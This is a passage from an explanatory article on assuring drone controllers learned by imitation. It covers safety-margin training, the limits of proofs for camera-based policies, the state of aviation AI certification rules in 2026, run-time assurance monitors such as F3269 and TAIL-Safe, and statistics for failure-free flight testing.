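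The training looks for the distribution within this limit where the learner and the expert differ most. The expert's commands and slopes on the recorded path provide approximate labels for these states. A further term penalizes the policy if its command would bring the drone too close to a safety limit. If there are n limits and δ is the allowed probability of breaking any of them, the required margin is

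ρ / √(δ/n)

With ρ = 2 cm, two limits and δ = 5%, the drone should stay about 13 cm from each limit. For δ = 1%, the margin grows to 28 cm.

The theoretical bounds depend on several assumptions:

- The engineers know a linear model of the drone and can measure its full state.
- Apart from random noise, the unknown forces act through the same channels as the drone's commands. A steady sideways wind on a level quadrotor does not, because neither thrust nor torque directly opposes it.
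- The expert recovers from small command errors, its slopes are available, and there are enough demonstrations.
- The learned policy brings neighboring flight paths together, and the adaptive controller has suitable settings.
- Flat boundaries enclose the safe region. It can be a box or a straight corridor, but not the space around a tree.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose ρ by experiment instead of calculating it, and training can reduce imitation error by allowing a larger safety penalty. The case study therefore demonstrates the method but does not prove that the simulated drone is safe.

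### The circle that touched its limits

In the case study, a neural network imitates a planner that guides a simulated drone around a horizontal circle with a radius of 0.8 m. The network has two layers of 32 neurons and learned from ten recorded flights of 150 points each. It updates the drone's desired position and heading ten times a second, and a conventional controller balances the drone.

The drone must not go beyond 0.8 m in either the x or the y direction, so a circle of this radius around the origin touches both limits. The standard Taylor series policy crossed the limits even without disturbances, and with disturbances the drone strayed farther from the circle. The adaptive controller brought it closer again, but it still crossed the limits. After the new training was added to the adaptive controller, the drone left the circle near the limits to avoid crossing them and stayed in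 the safe region.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan show these flights in plots but give no rate of violations. They added the search for difficult states and the safety penalty at the same time, so the test does not show how much each contributed. A useful comparison would be a standard copy of an expert that leaves some room for errors, as tube MPC does, by flying a slightly smaller circle.

### Why camera input resists these proofs

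These proofs start from a short list of state values. For a camera policy, a reachability program would also have to bound every image that the camera could record from a set of states, which requires a mathematical model of the scene, including trunks, leaves and light. Everett and colleagues say that engineers will need realistic models of sensors such as cameras and lidar before they can use these methods on real safety-critical systems. A Gaussian splat can be used to calculate the image from each position, but a proof based on it would apply only to the scene as reconstructed.

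Bounding each pixel separately does not solve the problem, because the resulting set also contains images that no camera could record. If the drone moves 1 cm sideways, pixels along the edge of a trunk can change from dark to bright, and the set allows each of them to take any brightness in between, regardless of the others. Ignoring the connection between values also made the two-neuron bound too wide. Splitting the set into smaller pieces is infeasible, because the forest drone's images had 76,800 pixels, and halving the brightness range of each would give 2⁷⁶⁸⁰⁰ pieces.

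Engineers can instead process the camera images with separate software, as in MonoRace, and analyze only the control network. They then treat errors in the estimated position and velocity as sensor noise, and the proof holds as long as those errors stay within a stated limit. They need other evidence that the errors do stay within it, because a sensor can suddenly become unreliable, as MonoRace's accelerometer did in hard turns.

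## What aviation rules and flight tests can establish

A proof about a controller trained by imitation covers only the vehicle model, disturbances and sensor errors that the engineers included in it. An aviation authority can use such a proof when deciding whether the drone may fly near people, but it also has to consider what the proof leaves out, such as failed sensors, unsuitable training data and a pilot who reacts too late.

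A success rate does little to settle these questions, because it doesn't show whether the failed flights ended in an empty field or on a crowded path. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, conventional certification requires engineers to trace every function of the software to a written requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. They must also examine how the software behaves with invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and broken equipment. A neural network is difficult to certify this way, because nobody can trace one of its weights to a requirement such as "stay 2 m away from people".

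In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests questions that an authority could ask a developer. They cover where the system may operate, how the developer chose the data, whether the tests include abnormal conditions, how anyone would notice declining performance after deployment, and whether the human's role is realistic. The orchard drone's developers would have to state the row spacing, season and wind in which it may fly, and explain why a pilot who has watched ten uneventful minutes of flight would still react in time to a branch.

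### The rules in late 2026

No rule written specifically for neural networks was yet in force for drones in Europe. The most developed guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, which EASA describes as a first set of objectives and not yet definitive guidance. It divides AI systems into three levels. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all. The orchard drone would probably be Level 2 because its pilot is ready to step in. A drone that avoids trees with nobody watching would be Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover.

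Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, 2026, adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

The binding rules are meant to come from a separate process. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The Act has only a limited direct effect here because, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, it leaves sectors such as civil aviation to add AI requirements to their own legislation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the EU's main drone regulations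 among those to be amended.

Engineers also need a standard for how to produce the evidence. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing one together as ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the draft drew about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and had a publication target of June 2026. In autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, and a separate report on reinforcement learning was due in June 2027.

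The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It favors starting with low-risk uses but sets no requirements that a developer could meet to obtain approval.

SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, is already in use. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it to assess a whole drone operation. The operator rates the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting other aircraft. The ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. Together, the two ratings determine how much evidence the operator must supply. An operator could therefore need far less evidence to fly the same forest drone over an empty, closed-off wood than over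 a public park.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover networks frozen after training? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | advisory | yes, mainly those trained on labeled data |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | draft of advisory guidance | yes, including reinforcement learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | proposal, not binding | yes, if they assist people or work with them |
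| ED-324/ARP6983 | draft of a voluntary standard | yes, but only those trained on labeled data |
| FAA roadmap | advisory plan | yes, as "learned" AI |
| SORA | accepted method in the EU for a risk assessment that the law requires | no specific method for them |

### What a copied controller would have to show

Behavior cloning has an advantage under these documents because it is a form of supervised learning, which they cover best. They should also cover a network trained with DAgger if its weights stay fixed in service, since its final training is an ordinary fit to labeled data. MonoRace's racing network, which was trained with reinforcement learning, would not be covered until guidance on that method is issued.

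The severity of a possible failure limits the advantage. Aviation engineers give each part of a system an assurance level, from A for parts whose failure could be catastrophic to E for parts that do not affect safety. EASA says it will not accept machine learning parts at level A or B at first. The draft ED-324 also goes no higher than level C. If a network's failure alone could send a heavy drone into a crowd, the network would probably need level A or B, so neither document would cover it.

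For less critical uses, developers have to provide what EASA calls learning assurance. They must show, with suitable confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs as required, including on new data and under disturbance. The data must be correct, complete and representative of the conditions in service.

That last requirement is a problem for a copied controller, because a data set can represent the expert's flights well but the copy's flights badly, as in *Aero-VPA*. A developer would therefore need closed-loop tests in addition to any check of the recordings.

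The first learned systems expected to pass certification avoid this difficulty because they don't fly the aircraft. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun alerts and the detection of other aircraft.

### Run-time assurance

Developers can also leave the network at a low assurance level and rely on other parts for safety. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this arrangement. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, flies the drone. A monitor compares the drone's state with a safety limit, and if the drone gets too close to the limit, a switch hands control to a simpler, trusted controller. Developers have to certify the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller to a high standard, but not the network. F3269 is voluntary unless an authority requires it or accepts it as a way to comply with a rule. It applies however developers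 built the untrusted controller.

The arrangement works only if the monitor reacts early enough. Suppose a drone flies at speed v toward a wall and can brake at b. If t is the time needed to notice the danger, switch controllers and start braking, the monitor must act at a distance of at least

vt + v²/2b

With t = 0.3 seconds and b = 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 4 m at 5 m/s and 13 m at 10 m/s. Lee's shield stores only surfaces within 10 m, so at 10 m/s it would take over too late to stop the drone before a collision. Having the shield take over at a greater distance makes the drone safer but causes more unnecessary takeovers, which can prevent the drone from finishing its task.

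The drone must also have a safe maneuver available. A quadrotor can often stop and hover, but not with an empty battery or without a reliable position estimate, and landing on a busy road is unsafe. The trusted controller must also be able to recover the drone from its state at takeover. A controller designed for gentle flight may not recover a racing drone that is banked steeply a meter above the ground. Engineers can avoid this problem by allowing the network's command only if a checked escape maneuver will still be available afterwards, as Clement and colleagues did with their stored backup plans.

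The monitor also needs reliable sensors, preferably different from the ones the network uses. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once every 100 hours on average, and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an error gets through once every 100,000 hours. But suppose one error in ten happens because the camera can't detect a wire, and the monitor uses the same camera. Then an error gets through at least once every 1,000 hours, however good the rest of the monitor is. Adding a different type of sensor, such as radar, would help more here than improving the monitoring software.

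### TAIL-Safe: a monitor for imitation policies

A monitor that keeps a drone from hitting a wall can compare the drone's distance from the wall with a limit. It's harder to write a rule for when a policy that works from camera images is about to fail, so in *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained a monitor to recognize this. They built the monitor for a robot arm that picks up objects, not for a drone.

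At each moment, the software scores whether the object is in view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network combines the scores into one number, h, which is positive when the task still looks feasible. Its weights change during the task, since the gripper inevitably hides the object at the end. A second network, Q, predicts the lowest value that h will reach if the policy continues. Leaving out a discount for later moments,

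Q = min(h₀, h₁, h₂, …)

If the next four values are 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, their average is positive, but Q is −0.1, so the monitor intervenes at once. It then changes the command in small steps in the direction that raises Q, until Q is no longer negative or it has made ten attempts.

The researchers needed examples of failure to train Q, so they reconstructed the workspace as a Gaussian splat from 100 photographs and ran the policy about 500 times per task with disturbances. About 40% of these runs failed.

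Without the monitor, the policy on the real arm picked up a piece of candy in 25% of runs and moved an object to a bowl in 20%. With the monitor, it succeeded in all 50 runs of each task. The baseline figures contain a small error, since 25% of the stated 50 runs is 12.5, but the improvement is far too large for this error to explain.

In the comparison with other monitors, five separately trained copies of the policy tended to give the same wrong command, so their disagreement was barely better than chance at detecting failure. This matters for drones because the emergency brake in *Aero-VPA* relied on a similar signal and was inactive just before the crashes that Lee traced. Another learned monitor detected unsafe states well, but following its corrections led back to safety in only 6.9% of cases.

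Ahmed and Begum call their assurance empirical. They expect it to hold only if objects are within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their usual positions. On held-out data, the monitor classified 0.84% of unsafe cases as safe. This error rate is for single decisions, not whole runs, so it can't be converted directly into an accident rate.

TAIL-Safe also lacks the independent trusted controller used in the F3269 arrangement. The same learned function, Q, detects the danger and chooses the correction, so an error in Q can make both wrong. A drone would also need different scores, because it does not grasp anything. The average warning came 0.41 seconds before failure. A drone that immediately braked at 5 m/s² could stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in that time only if it was flying at 4.1 m/s or less.

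### How many flights without a crash

Suppose every flight has the same probability p of failing and the flights are independent. The probability of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n flights without a failure, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n per flight. This limit is about 3% after 100 flights and about 6% after the 50 successful runs of each TAIL-Safe task. The approximation overestimates the limit for very short series, but the exact limit after five flights without a failure, as in several of the SOUS VIDE tests, is still 45%. If one flight in a longer series of n flights fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

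The same reasoning applies to flight hours. To support a rate of one failure per million hours, a drone must fly about 3 million hours without a failure. That is 342 years of continuous flight for one drone, or about 125 days for a fleet of 1,000. The orchard drone, whose battery lasts 13 minutes, would need almost 14 million flights.

Research results can be far from such a figure. In the park, the forest drone of 2012 flew about 50 m between failures at about 1 m/s, which is about one failure every 50 seconds, or 72 an hour. This rate is estimated from only about 16 failures, and if they were independent, the true rate was probably between about 41 and 117 an hour. At 72 an hour, a monitor that caught 99.9% of the failures would still miss one about every 14 hours.

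SORA's attention to the people below matters because not every failure hurts someone. Suppose the goal is at most one injury per million hours, and one crash in 100 injures a person. The drone may crash up to once per 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours without a crash would support the claim that it meets this limit. Keeping people away reduces the required testing further. But the developers also need evidence that only one crash in 100 injures someone, and a drone that follows a person will crash near people more often than one that inspects a field.

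### Why new conditions void the estimate

The formula assumes that the test flights are a random sample of the flights the drone will make in service. Suppose a drone completes 100 test flights in calm air, and its developers claim a failure rate of at most 3%. In service, a tenth of its flights take place in strong wind, and half of those fail. The overall failure rate is then at least 5%, and more test flights in calm air would not have revealed this.

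Changes that seem minor to a person can have the same effect. The SOUS VIDE drone flew cleanly in its usual room, but those flights were almost no evidence of how it would fly there after the researchers removed or covered some objects.

If a drone flies the same route 100 times in one afternoon, the light, the trees and the airframe barely change, so those flights are much weaker evidence than 100 flights at different sites and in different weather. Simulation can provide millions of hours of flight in a wide range of weather, but the resulting limit applies to the simulated drone, and MonoRace's simulated crash rates differed from the real ones.

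Retraining creates a new controller, so the old test record no longer applies directly. The new controller may be worse, as seems to have happened after the second round of DAgger in *Aero-VPA*. A developer who retrains the network after every crash therefore cannot add the failure-free hours of earlier versions to those of the latest.

For these reasons, EASA links the evidence to a declared operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system may be used. Its approach also includes monitoring after deployment. For a drone, the domain might specify the maximum wind, the minimum light, the payload and the type of terrain. Some limits are easy to check in flight, because a drone can measure its speed and estimate the wind. Detecting that a forest differs in some important way from those in its tests is much harder.
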